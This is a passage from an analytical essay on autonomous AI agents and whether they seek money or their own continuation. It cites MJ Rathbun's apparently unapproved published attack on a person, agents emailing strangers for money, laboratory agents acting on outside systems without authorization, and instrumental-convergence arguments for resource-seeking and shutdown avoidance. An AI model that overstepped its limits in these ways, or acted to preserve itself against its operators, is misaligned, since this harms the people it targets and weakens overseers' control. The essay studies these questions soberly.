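Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. He supported the first explanation by noting that the agent researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could, and that their style differed from the operator's, even in the shape of the apostrophes. But the operator remains anonymous, has released no logs, and could have sent a message at any time during the 59 hours. Somebody also launched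 a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral. Shambaugh thought this was probably the work of opportunists, but the cryptocurrency means an operator might have profited from the publicity.

His estimate seems reasonable, though it is one person's judgment and depends partly on a stranger's word. If it is right, the agent chose how to pursue a goal the operator had set, and the operator says one of its steps came as a surprise. The operator's "dont ask me" suggests that the agent had been checking in and that the operator told it to stop. The operator chose to let the agent act without approval, and could have reversed that decision with another short message.

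Shambaugh based his 5 percent figure partly on a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He cited the study as finding that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity, but it measured something different.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where agents post and comment, opened at the end of January 2026. Within days, screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and denouncing humanity had spread around the world. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this came from agents that no human was prompting at the time.

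Li's method uses OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that starts an agent at regular intervals. On Moltbook the default interval was at least four hours. An agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, while a person who prompts it at odd moments should disrupt that rhythm. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a value a little under 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours have the same average but give about 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by humans.

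The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days. Of the 55,932 accounts, only 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for a score. Among those, 15.3 percent fell in the autonomous range, 54.8 percent in the human-influenced range and 29.9 percent between them. The 54.8 percent is the share of these more active accounts with irregular timing, so it doesn't mean that humans wrote more than half of the posts.

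Irregular timing can also arise without a human. An agent decides at each heartbeat whether to post, comment or do nothing, and Li counts only posts. If it posts at random with probability *p* each time, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats would score about 0.7 and count as unclear, even without any human involvement. The score could be higher still if the owner switches the computer off at night. The accounts classed as autonomous for their regular timing posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, which doesn't fit a timer set to four hours or more.

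Li had no test accounts whose operation was already known, and an account's timing was unrelated to how promotional its posts were or who owned it. The main check was therefore unplanned, and came from a security breach that took Moltbook offline on 31 January. After the site reopened on 3 February, every operator had to log their agents in again. Li reports that accounts with irregular timing returned first, which would fit with humans actively running them. But elsewhere in the paper, Li attributes a surge of regular accounts after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before human operators did. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although the dates and times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Because of these inconsistencies, the test can't confirm the classification.

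The evidence from the breach is firmer. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Li also cites the news outlet 404 Media, which found that the exposed system let people post as any agent. Humans could therefore easily run agents in bulk, and could also impersonate them.

Li's paper also includes a clear case of a platform shaping what its agents wrote. Before the shutdown, 17.2 percent of posts used phrases such as "my human" for an agent's owner. Moltbook's instructions to every agent suggested that it "share something you helped your human with today", so the phrase could spread without a person writing or ordering any of those posts, even though it looked like a custom that agents had developed among themselves. Pleas about shrinking balances could spread across iLands in a similar way.

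Later researchers had more data but still couldn't reliably separate autonomous agents from human-controlled ones. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 61 days and 175,036 agents, but reports no way to tell whether a given agent was autonomous, human-directed or human-operated. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) states that only autonomous agents populated the network, yet it attributes a modest daytime rise in posting to the hours when human operators started sessions. Lewis selected three agents whose precise timestamps, she argues, rule out direct human control. Even if she is right, a person may have written the files that defined the agents' identities.

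*When Agents Talk* (2026) treats those files as the main human influence, because they specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It describes a Moltbook agent as "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". That is probably right for most agents, though it underestimates the independence of those that edit their own files.

Timing can show at most that a person wasn't prompting each post. The program that repeats one advertisement every four hours would have almost no variation in the intervals between its posts (a coefficient of variation near zero), so Li would class it as autonomous.

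### How people run agents at work

Model providers can see more than outsiders because their records include what an agent received as well as what it did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of these records from late 2025 and early 2026. One comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

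In Claude Code, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped or its user stepped in. The 99.9th percentile of run length, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, then fell somewhat. It didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that its models could already work more independently than users let them.

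Users also relied less on step-by-step approval as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rose to above 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its runs compared with 5 percent for newcomers. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching for trouble, which is still a form of supervision.

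For the wider sample of tool calls, Anthropic had Claude judge from the context whether a person was involved. Claude found some human involvement in 73 percent of calls, ranging from 87 percent on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because, in its checks, Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none but was rarely wrong when it found no one. However, the figures would miss any later review by a customer that Anthropic couldn't see.

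Only 0.8 percent of the calls looked irreversible, and Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so a solicitation is an unusual action in this sample. The sample did include a group of agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. A high score meant only that an agent appeared to operate independently of explicit instructions, and someone may well have told these agents to seek a profit.

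Staufer and colleagues' index covers more companies but relies on what they publish. Staufer and colleagues tried some of the products but did not systematically test how they behaved. They rated ordinary chat assistants at levels 1 to 3, because these usually wait for the user after each turn. Agents that operate a web browser reached levels 4 and 5 and gave users little chance to intervene once a task had begun. Business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 after a company had set them up, starting when an email arrived or a database changed. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but found no documented way to stop 4 that ran autonomously.

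These ratings can't show how common independence is among agents in general, because the index admits only products that reach at least level 2 and favours large developers and popular services. Its cutoff at the end of 2025 excludes iLands, and its 30 agents don't include OpenClaw. A survey reported by the trade news site PPC Land suggests that full independence is rare inside companies. Only 4 percent of teams let agents act without any human approval, while 38.1 percent approved every action and 52.6 percent approved some. The quality of this industry survey is uncertain, but its finding fits Anthropic's picture of mixed supervision.

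The index also shows that companies do little to help outsiders identify an agent. For 21 of the 30 products, it found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six products present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets a site confirm which product sent them. A similar signature could have proved that Pip's email came from iLands, but not whether Pip's user had ordered it.

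### Given goals and chosen steps

The evidence that agents act without approval is strong. Anthropic could observe it in its own records, and companies sell products designed to work that way. This is also the easiest kind of independence to explain, since it is usually a setting someone has switched on. An iLands user who never sees the emails an agent sends has made much the same choice as MJ Rathbun's operator, perhaps without realising it.

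There is good evidence that agents choose their own steps, and those steps can go well beyond what anyone had in mind. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that their own agents had acted on outside systems without authorization. Those agents ran on their developers' computers and at the developers' expense, so they were not supporting themselves. But these incidents make it hard to argue that an agent will do only what its operator would have approved. If Pip's user only asked it to stay active, Pip could plausibly have decided on its own to contact Shevlin, offer portraits and appeal to his research.

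There is much less evidence that a deployed agent has chosen its own goal. The operator gave MJ Rathbun its main task, people wrote the files that shaped most Moltbook agents, and the users and PawLogic supplied the purposes and incentives on iLands. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, goes further and states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. However, it cites a 2025 paper for this, so the claim predates both Moltbook and iLands.

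An agent would most plausibly acquire a new goal gradually. If it rewrites its own personality file, many small edits could move it toward an aim that its owner never wrote and wouldn't recognise. Shambaugh thought something like this had probably contributed to MJ Rathbun's attack, though even then the agent was still trying to get its code accepted. Owners could easily miss the change, because they would have to compare old and new versions of a file they may not have opened for weeks.

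The comparison would be simple for the iLands emails. Pip was 12 days old when it wrote to Shevlin, so its whole history would fit in a short document containing the purpose its user wrote, the instructions iLands added, any messages from the user and every change to its memory. PawLogic presumably holds most of this and could publish it with the user's consent. Readers could then see whether anyone had told Pip to look for money before it, as it put it, decided to write.

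## What a plea for money shows about an agent's aims

Even if PawLogic published Pip's records and they showed that nobody had told Pip to look for money, a desire to go on existing would be only one of several possible causes of Pip's email to Shevlin.

A message such as "I need $20 to keep running" has at least four explanations. Someone may have told the agent to earn money, perhaps by giving it a purpose like "become a successful freelancer". The agent may be playing a persona. Its set-up describes a small digital creature that must support itself, and the model writes what such a character would write, drawing on stories in its training text about machines that fear being switched off. The agent may want money as an instrumental goal, which is a goal that serves another one, such as completing a research project in which every step uses tokens that cost money. Or it may value its own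 continuation and would want the money even if it had nothing left to do.

A language model could write the same sentence in all four cases, so the wording can't show which one applies. A better test would be to change one thing about the agent and see whether the requests stop.

| If the agent asks because... | Remove the instruction to earn | Remove the persona | Remove the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
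| someone told it to earn | It stops | It continues, in plainer language | It continues, but has to give another reason |
| it is playing a persona | It continues | It stops | It probably continues, because the character still calls for it |
| money helps with a task | It continues while the task needs money | It continues, in plainer language | It stops, unless the task has other costs |
| it values its own continuation | It continues | It continues | It stops asking, but resists other threats, such as deletion |

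An agent that only wants to finish its task and an agent that values its own continuation would behave alike in most of these tests, since both want tokens while there is work to do. To tell them apart, someone would have to finish the task or give it to another agent that could do it equally well. The first agent would then have little reason to keep asking for tokens.

Every iLands agent has a purpose, a character and a limited balance, so the emails that Sebo and others received fit all four explanations. PawLogic is much better placed than the recipients to find out more. It could remove the character descriptions from a thousand of its agents, lift the token limit for another thousand, and compare how many emails each group sent with the number sent by unchanged agents.

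MJ Rathbun offers a little evidence for the persona explanation. The agent said its mission was to bootstrap its own existence, but that mission appears in neither its personality file nor the operator's account of its instructions. The model was told that it was a gifted programmer and may have added the mission itself. But this is only one agent, and the account comes from an anonymous operator.

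### The argument that most goals lead to money

People predicted that AI systems would seek money as a means to other goals long before language models could send email. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system that looks ahead and picks the action that best serves its goal will develop certain tendencies that nobody programmed. According to the summary in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), such a system will try to become more efficient, keep its goal unchanged, gain resources and avoid being shut down.

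Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess. In a later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot needs computing power to run and could use money to pay for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, even though its goal is harmless.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. It has three premises:

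1. An intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it wants for its own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. For most of those goals, and in most situations, having more resources and staying active would make success more likely.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognise this and act on it.

If all three are true, an intelligent agent will probably look for resources and try to keep running, whatever its designers built it for. An agent with a goal for next year is more likely to achieve it if it is still running then, even if it has no desire to live. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He pointed out that most people have a good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

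Bostrom also thought that a modest goal might not limit the resources an agent seeks. An agent that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as checking had no downside for it. On iLands, every check would use tokens, so an agent would have a reason to stop.

Bostrom limited the thesis in ways that matter for agents like Pip. Software can be copied, so the survival of one copy may be unimportant to an agent whose goal another copy could pursue. Dormancy on iLands is milder than the loss of a copy because it is reversible, and an agent with no deadline loses little by waiting, provided that somebody eventually buys it tokens. Bostrom added that agents without an easy way of getting resources may often find it not worth the effort.

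### Whether agents have goals of that kind

The premise about varied goals assumes that an agent has a final goal. Gallow mentions two doubts about this in *Instrumental Divergence* before setting them aside. Plenty of technology does useful work without wanting anything, and smarter technology might be the same. Also, an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random from all possible desires.

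Defenders of the thesis can reply that developers don't know which goals they have instilled in an agent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) sets out the argument that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal, and that it is hard to be confident an agent has the intended one until it is out in the world. He is unsure how hard this will be.

The uncertainty about goals matters less on iLands, where users write their agents' goals. The platform charges for every action, so an agent needs tokens whether its goal is to draw portraits or to study architecture. PawLogic has in effect made the premise about usefulness true for nearly every agent it hosts. The doubt about whether an agent has any final goal is more serious. If a model is only playing the part of a struggling freelancer, the money may serve no further goal.

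### Whether resources help with most goals

Gallow tested the premise about usefulness mathematically. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown, and gave each way the world could turn out a number for how well it would satisfy her. He chose the numbers at random, so that no outcome had an advantage and her liking for one said nothing about her liking for another. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. This is the average of the numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome would be if she performed that act:

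expected utility of act A = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

Here D(W) is how well outcome W satisfies Sia, and P_A(W) is the probability of W if she does A. Gallow proved that for any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. She is therefore no more likely to prefer acquiring resources than leaving them alone.

That result is less damaging to Bostrom's thesis than it looks, because it compares complete plans, while the thesis is about what good plans have in common. Suppose Sia has ten plans, each equally likely to be her favourite, and nine of them begin with earning some money. No plan is better than any other on average, but there is a 90 percent chance that her favourite begins with earning money. It is also odd to assume that whether Sia likes one outcome is unrelated to whether she likes a very similar one.

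Gallow's other results give Bostrom some support. Sia tends to make choices that leave her more choices later. If someone offers her five prizes one at a time and she can keep only one, she passes up the first unless it is her favourite, so she waits four times out of five. In many decisions she also tends to keep her desires as they are.

However, an agent may risk its survival to keep its options open. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. She could take the safe option in the first round or in any of many later ones, so most of the possible plans begin with pulling the trigger. If she settles on a whole plan in advance, she will probably play.

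Sia is also biased towards acts with predictable results. The value of an act with a certain result depends on one outcome, while the value of an act with many possible results tends to average out. The predictable act is therefore more often the best option available, and also more often the worst. Raising money by emailing strangers is very unpredictable, so this bias should make Sia less inclined to try it. When a reader asked about acts that offer more choices but less certainty, Gallow answered that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

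Tarsney, who works in a similar framework, reaches a conclusion closer to Bostrom's. He finds that power, which includes money and survival, is to some extent useful whatever an agent wants. But without knowing an agent's goals, it is often impossible to say which of its options would give it more power. An agent with a few tokens left could spend them on finding a customer or learning a skill, and the better choice depends on its goals. Tarsney thinks the thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and an agent with $4.75 in its wallet is very far from that position.

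Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for money to help with a goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that something can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together. If an agent wants to finish a report and also wants not to bother anyone, sending 50 emails to raise money for the report may do its goals more harm than good overall.

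### Whether an agent will act on it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that money would help an agent from the claim that the agent will go after it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow likewise says that being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because he values his time more than the wealth.

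Both examples involve ways of getting money that are wrong or very expensive, and sending an email is neither. If each email costs an agent two cents' worth of tokens and one recipient in a thousand buys something for $20, that sale covers the cost of the emails. Thorstad says he very much hopes to be paid every month, and few people would find that alarming.

He mainly argues against a much stronger claim, that agents will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. His criticism is persuasive, since that claim requires an agent to care about almost nothing else. But it does little to weaken the modest claim that an agent with bills to pay will often look for a cheap way to pay them, and a request for $20 is evidence only about this modest claim.

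The results of the iLands emails suggest that the agents weren't calculating very carefully. By their own accounts, they were selling almost nothing. An agent that wanted tokens only for a task should eventually have stopped spending them on emails that nobody answered. An agent that kept sending them seems more likely to have been following an instruction or acting out a persona. But it may not have known how rarely the emails worked, particularly if it kept poor records of its earlier attempts.

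### How an agent could come to value continuing

Training might also lead an agent to value survival or money for its own sake. Thorstad discusses a known problem, goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that works well in training and then pursues it in situations where it doesn't. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to pursue keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent trained to do jobs while keeping its balance above zero could come to value the balance for its own sake in the same way.

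Thorstad doubts that large language models will make mistakes like this on a dangerous scale, because they have learned so much about what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the problem, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent built on such a model would do when its balance has been falling for three weeks and nobody is asking it about ethics.

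A more direct test would be to tell a model that it is about to be shut down or run out of money, and record whether it interferes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* concludes that the empirical case that AI systems will be catastrophically hard to shut down needs substantially more evidence.

Such tests are difficult to design because the scenario can suggest the behaviour. If a model reads that engineers will delete it tonight and then finds the password that would let it escape, it might use the password because it values its survival, or because it is continuing a familiar story. A better test would place the threat among mundane details, give the model several other things to do, and include a matching version without the threat. If a model really did escape from a company's servers, the company would have to deal with the same consequences whatever the reason.

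### Eleven agents and a $5 card

Martin Monperrus and his colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm ran a simpler test. They gave agents money to see what they would do with it. Their paper, *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart* (Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues), describes offering eleven agents a prepaid credit card with $5 on it as a thank-you gift. The message gave the card details and a billing address, and told the agent that it could do whatever it wanted with the money on the internet, "But please spend it." It didn't mention charity. The team used real money, though they wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke research in computer science.

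Seven agents refused the gift. Three ran on Anthropic's Claude and the others on Gemini 3.1, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.1 and Minimax 2.5. Some said that an AI has no desires and can't own things. Others treated the gift as a security problem. The GPT 5.1 agent advised the researchers to freeze the card, and the Minimax agent decided that they were trying to make it use a stolen one.

Three agents gave the money to charity, two of them with some human help. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT 5.3, chose the Wikimedia Foundation and asked the researchers to make the payment. ChatGPT's browser agent filled in a donation form for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and asked for permission before submitting it. Its account had saved memories of its owner, a security researcher, and the agent explained that the charity suited his field. With memory switched off,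 the same agent gave to Doctors Without Borders.

The eleventh agent, ChatGPT's browser agent in an incognito window, acknowledged the task and started to deliberate, then stalled without refusing or spending anything.

No agent bought anything for itself, which is mildly reassuring. But the researchers gave the agents no bills, no instruction to earn money, no struggling character to play and no shrinking balance, so an agent that asks for money for any of those reasons would have had no reason to keep the $5. The result is evidence only against a general wish to keep running, and even an agent with that wish might not have known how to use $5 to keep itself running longer.

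The researchers also ran each set-up only once, so a second attempt might have gone differently. Three donations from three spenders is very little evidence. If 63 percent of agents that spent such a gift would buy something for themselves, all three spenders in a sample would still be donors about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The three weren't independent either, since all ran on OpenAI's models.

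The prompt probably affected the choices too. Under its instructions, each agent had to report afterwards how it had spent the money and why, and a donation is easy to justify to the person who gave you the money. One of the Claude agents, running in the folder that held the draft paper, identified the experiment and said it was "happy to be a data point that says 'no.'"

The refusals may be more useful than the donations for understanding the iLands emails. iLands agents reportedly use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If these companies' models turn down a gift in one set-up and ask strangers for $20 in another, the set-up probably explains much of the difference. The model versions may also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Cesarano and colleagues make a similar observation about Anthropic, which has had a Claude model run a small shop in its office, buying stock and setting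 prices.

*Making deals with AIs* describes another case, a tournament whose organisers let models decide how to use their share of a bounty. Gemini 2.0 Flash did ask for computing power for itself, to test its own answers for bias, and the organisers ran the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for its share to go to AI alignment research. Neither request was about staying in operation. As with the $5 card, though, the setting may have suggested these requests, since the tournament was about misaligned AI.

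Agents also ask for money that doesn't benefit them. Tekofsky reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that the agents in AI Village, a project where the public can watch AI agents work, raised about $2,000 for charity one year and $510 the next. An agent that can write a good appeal for a charity can also write one for itself, and neither appeal is reliable evidence of what the agent wants.

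### An agent rewarded for lasting

An agent can act as though it values survival without valuing it. Agents that bring in no money already go dormant, and an operator can add to this selection by rewarding agents for lasting. Suppose an operator runs fifty agents and, at the end of each month, keeps the five with the most tokens. He replaces the instructions and notes of the other forty-five with copies from those five. Even if he never told any agent to beg, whatever wording made strangers pay will soon spread to all fifty.

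A company could go further and train a model on the records of the agents that lasted longest. The habit of asking for money would then be part of the model and might appear even in an agent with no token limit, much as the agent trained on chests went on collecting keys. PawLogic plans to train future models on its agents' records, so it matters which agents it treats as successes.

An agent may therefore plead for money because its operator rewards it for doing so, even if it has no wish to survive. Proof that it has no such wish would be little comfort, because it could still collect money and look for ways to stay active. The operator could probably change the agent's behaviour easily by rewarding something else, but an operator who is making money from the agent has little reason to.

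## When an agent pays its own way

An agent makes money for its operator only if it brings in more than it costs to run. An agent with no operator would have to at least break even, or it would stop when its savings ran out. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a week or a month. It is an average of the possible outcomes that gives more weight to the likelier ones. The right-hand side adds up the costs of running the agent over the same period:

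- C_inf, inference, is what the model provider charges for the text that the model reads and writes. The agent pays it even when it has no work, because it has to read its notes and check its messages to find that out.
- C_tool is the price of outside services, such as a search engine or an image generator.
- C_cloud is the rent for a server and storage.
- C_tx is the fees for sending cryptocurrency.
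- C_retry is the cost of failed attempts. It is hard to predict, since according to McKinsey one run of a programming task can cost 30 times as much as another run of the same task.

Inference is often by far the largest cost. *The Real Cost of Running AI Agents 24/7*, a self-reported breakdown of one agent's month, lists $287 for model calls and only $15.50 for computing. The agent brought in about $205, so it lost nearly $100. The loss may have been larger, because about $200 of the income was a little-known cryptocurrency whose value the author had estimated, and the agent earned only about $5 if nobody would buy the coins.

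### Costs that never appear as bills

Self-funding also rules out subsidies, and the formula leaves out several of them. The easiest to overlook is starting capital. Suppose an agent costs $300 a month and has a one-in-ten chance each month of landing a job worth $3,000. Its expected revenue is $300 a month, so it meets the condition exactly. But if it starts with $300, it has a 90 percent chance of being broke after a month. To have a 90 percent chance of landing a job before the money runs out, it would need reserves for about 22 months, or $6,600, and whoever supplies that money also risks losing it.

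The agent that wrote to Schneier had $4.75 in its wallet and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. Somebody else had paid for its server and model budget, so it could have reached its target and still cost more than it made.

People also give agents their time, their names and their audiences. An operator may open a payment account for the agent, solve CAPTCHAs for it, or tell thousands of followers about it. A company would have to pay for the same help.

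Even the price of the model can include a subsidy. In *The 105× Subscription Leverage*, an agent that blogs as timetobuildbob calculated that its monthly model use would cost $21,000 at pay-per-use prices, but its operator had a $200 subscription. The provider may lose money on such a heavy user, or its pay-per-use price may be far above its costs. Either way, an agent that can afford $200 but not $21,000 depends on the provider continuing to offer the subscription.

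### An agent with $21.50

In August 2026 a developer in Poland gave an agent a server, a wallet and the job of paying for itself. The wallet held 21.50 USDC, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar. About a month later it held 22.61, according to the developer's funding application on Manifund, a site where people seek donors for their projects.

The developer estimated that the server cost $10 a day, or $300 for 30 days, which is about 270 times the $1.11 that the wallet gained. The figure in the application is 125 times, with no explanation for the difference. That figure would fit two weeks of server costs, so the server may have run for only part of the month, or the developer may have made a mistake.

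The agent seems to have been reasonably good at its work. It made 50 submissions for bounties, which are rewards for completing a task. The developer says that none were rejected and that two won first place, one of them against 128 people. Its wallet gained only about two cents per submission, which is oddly low for an agent that won twice. The prizes may have been tiny, or the organisers may not have paid them yet. The agent may also have spent some of its income, since the gain is only what remained after any spending.

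All of the agent's income came from bounties that people had posted, and it never sold anything. At the $20 many iLands agents ask for, it would have needed 15 paid jobs a month just to pay for its server.

Ten dollars a day is a high price for a server. If the agent had rented computing for $15.50 a month, like the one in *The Real Cost*, the gap would have been about 14 times. But the application gives no figure for model calls. Adding that agent's $287 model bill would bring the total to about $303 a month, or roughly $10 a day again.

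The developer was asking for $8,000, roughly 7,200 times what the agent had earned, to continue the study for six months. The request for money is a reason to be careful with the striking numbers, though it isn't obvious that a donor would prefer a failing agent to a successful one. The agent drafted the application and the developer corrected it. The wallet is public, so outsiders can check the balance, but they can't check the cost of the server. The developer acknowledges that one agent run by one person can't show whether agents in general are unable to cover their own costs.

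A few other agents have published similar accounts. One, which blogs as samiopenlife, reported in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* that it had a budget of $30 a day and found one paying client, in its second week. Another, which calls itself Satoshi, sells a service for 10 sats a time (a sat is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin). It wrote that it was nowhere near the 3,500 to 4,000 sales a month it needed, and that its operator paid for inference, its largest cost. Its bookkeeping is unreliable. It had tied up 1.4 million sats and calculated the cost of that capital, at 3 percent a year, as 350 sats a month, but the correct figure is 3,500.

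These accounts are a biased sample. An agent that writes about its losses may be asking for help. samiopenlife, for example, ends its post by offering a $5 collection of essays, and would have to sell six copies a day to cover its budget. An operator whose agent had found a reliable way to make money would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Whether agents buy from one another

Agents might buy from other agents even if people rarely do. x402 is a payment system designed for such purchases. A program requests data or a service from a website, and the site replies with a price. The program then signs a payment, usually in USDC, and a company called a facilitator submits it to a blockchain and pays the network fee. The site delivers what the program asked for, and neither side needs a bank card.

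On 21 August the Polish developer went through the x402 registry, a directory of services that agents can buy. Its 15,155 listings had together brought in about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift-card service accounted for 68 percent of that, and the median listing made two cents a month. The other services shared about $10,000, enough to pay for 34 servers at $300 each. By the end of August, the registry had shrunk to 14,441 listings. The developer also found that none of the 290 agents offering their services on OpenTask, a marketplace, had ever won a contract.

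An independent study, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found a similarly small market. It examined 280 days of x402 payments on the blockchain Base, up to June 2026, and counted about 137 million payments worth $44.1 million. It then traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went next.

Much of the money returned to its source. In one case, a funder put $10,000 into a group of 337 wallets, which made 31.5 million payments to a single hub. About 98 percent of the money that reached the hub returned to the funder. Such circular payments are cheap to make because the facilitator covers the fees. Ling and colleagues classed 21 percent of all payments as fictitious and another 64 percent as internal to a linked group of wallets. Some of the internal payments, though, could reflect real sales that a company settled in its own accounts.

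Ling and colleagues counted $20.3 million in payments after excluding only the fictitious ones. They could show that $187,861 of this went to services in the x402 catalogue from payers with no detectable link to them. That is about $20,000 every 30 days, close to the developer's figure, although the dates and methods differ. Most of the rest went to unidentified addresses, some of which may belong to real businesses.

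Among the 624 catalogue sellers that had ever received a payment, median lifetime revenue was $3.96, enough to rent a $10-a-day server for less than ten hours. Only 97 had taken in $100 or more.

Other trackers give different totals. An article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC gives figures of $24 million, a little over $3 million and less than $2 million for the same 30 days. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts the volume since May 2025 at about $15 million after adjustments, an average of 14 cents per payment. A seller would need about 2,200 payments of that size a month to cover $300.

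Four Pillars (2026), a cryptocurrency research firm, is more optimistic. It reports that the artificial share of transactions fell from around 90 percent to between 20 and 30 percent. It also reports that total transactions fell, so the smaller artificial share doesn't necessarily mean that sellers earned more.

The upper estimate from Ling and colleagues, about $2.2 million every 30 days, would support roughly 7,200 agents at $300 each if they shared it equally. The lower estimate would support 67. Both are far below the number of active agents that iLands alone claims.

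### The tokens that iLands users do not buy

Inc. Russia cites Tang as saying that users buy 80 percent of the tokens. This doesn't establish that agents earn the other 20 percent, or that any of them pay their own way.

Tokens can circulate among agents. Suppose users buy 100 tokens for their agents, and those agents spend 25 of them hiring other agents. The agents have then received 125 tokens, 100 from users and 25 from one another. Users bought exactly 80 percent of that total, but the other 20 percent brought in no money from outside. PawLogic could also have given some tokens away to attract new users.

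An average also doesn't show how income is spread among the agents. An average of 20 percent could mean that every agent earned a fifth of what it used and none broke even, or that a fifth of the agents covered all their costs and the rest earned nothing. PawLogic could also lose money on an agent that earned all its tokens, if the company sold tokens for less than it paid the model providers.

PawLogic could settle this by publishing, for each agent, the tokens it used, the tokens it received from human clients, and what its model calls cost the company. Readers could then compare Pip's two reported payments with its costs.

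### A computer paid for by prompt packs

Some agents have reportedly made substantial sales. In February 2026, the operator of an agent called Earendel gave it $50 and challenged it to earn $750 for a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. *I gave my AI agent $50*, the operator's account on the business forum Indie Hackers, says that Earendel made $880 in a week from 26 sales of prompt packs, which are sets of ready-made instructions for AI models.

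On the first day, the agent made $3.55 from one buyer. The next day, a Reddit post by the operator drew more than 200,000 views, and downloads of the free pack rose from 43 to 156. Most of the money arrived on the sixth and seventh days in a few large payments, including $150 and $77. The Reddit traffic had faded by then, and the agent had also told its story on X, so the Reddit post may not have brought in every large buyer.

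Buyers could pay $12 or more for the full pack. If all 26 buyers had paid $12, the total would have been $312, less than half the price of the computer. The operator thought that people were "voting for the experiment" as well as buying a document. That seems right, so it would be difficult to repeat these sales every week with the same experiment.

The operator also ordered the computer, presumably owns it, set up the software, approved the agent's posts on X and clicked the buttons it couldn't. Earendel may well have covered the cost of the model for the week, though the account doesn't include that figure. The operator still provided the labour and much of the audience.

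### Felix

Felix is the strongest candidate for an agent that pays its own way. It runs on OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude. Its operator, the writer Nat Eliason, told it to build a company that would make a million dollars without human employees. According to Bankless' *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026), an interview with Eliason, Felix wrote its first product overnight, a $29 guide to setting up an AI agent, and built a website to sell it. Sales of the guide reached about $41,000 in roughly a month.

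Some of the larger claims about Felix's income include cryptocurrency. One widely shared claim was that it made $300,000 in a month. The newsletter Ultrathink breaks down a similar total into $60,000 through the payment company Stripe, $85,000 in the cryptocurrency ether and $150,000 in tokens. The token figure was a market value, and selling that many tokens could have lowered their price. The ether probably came at least partly from fees on trading in a FELIX coin. Eliason told Bankless that someone else had launched one and assigned its fees to him.

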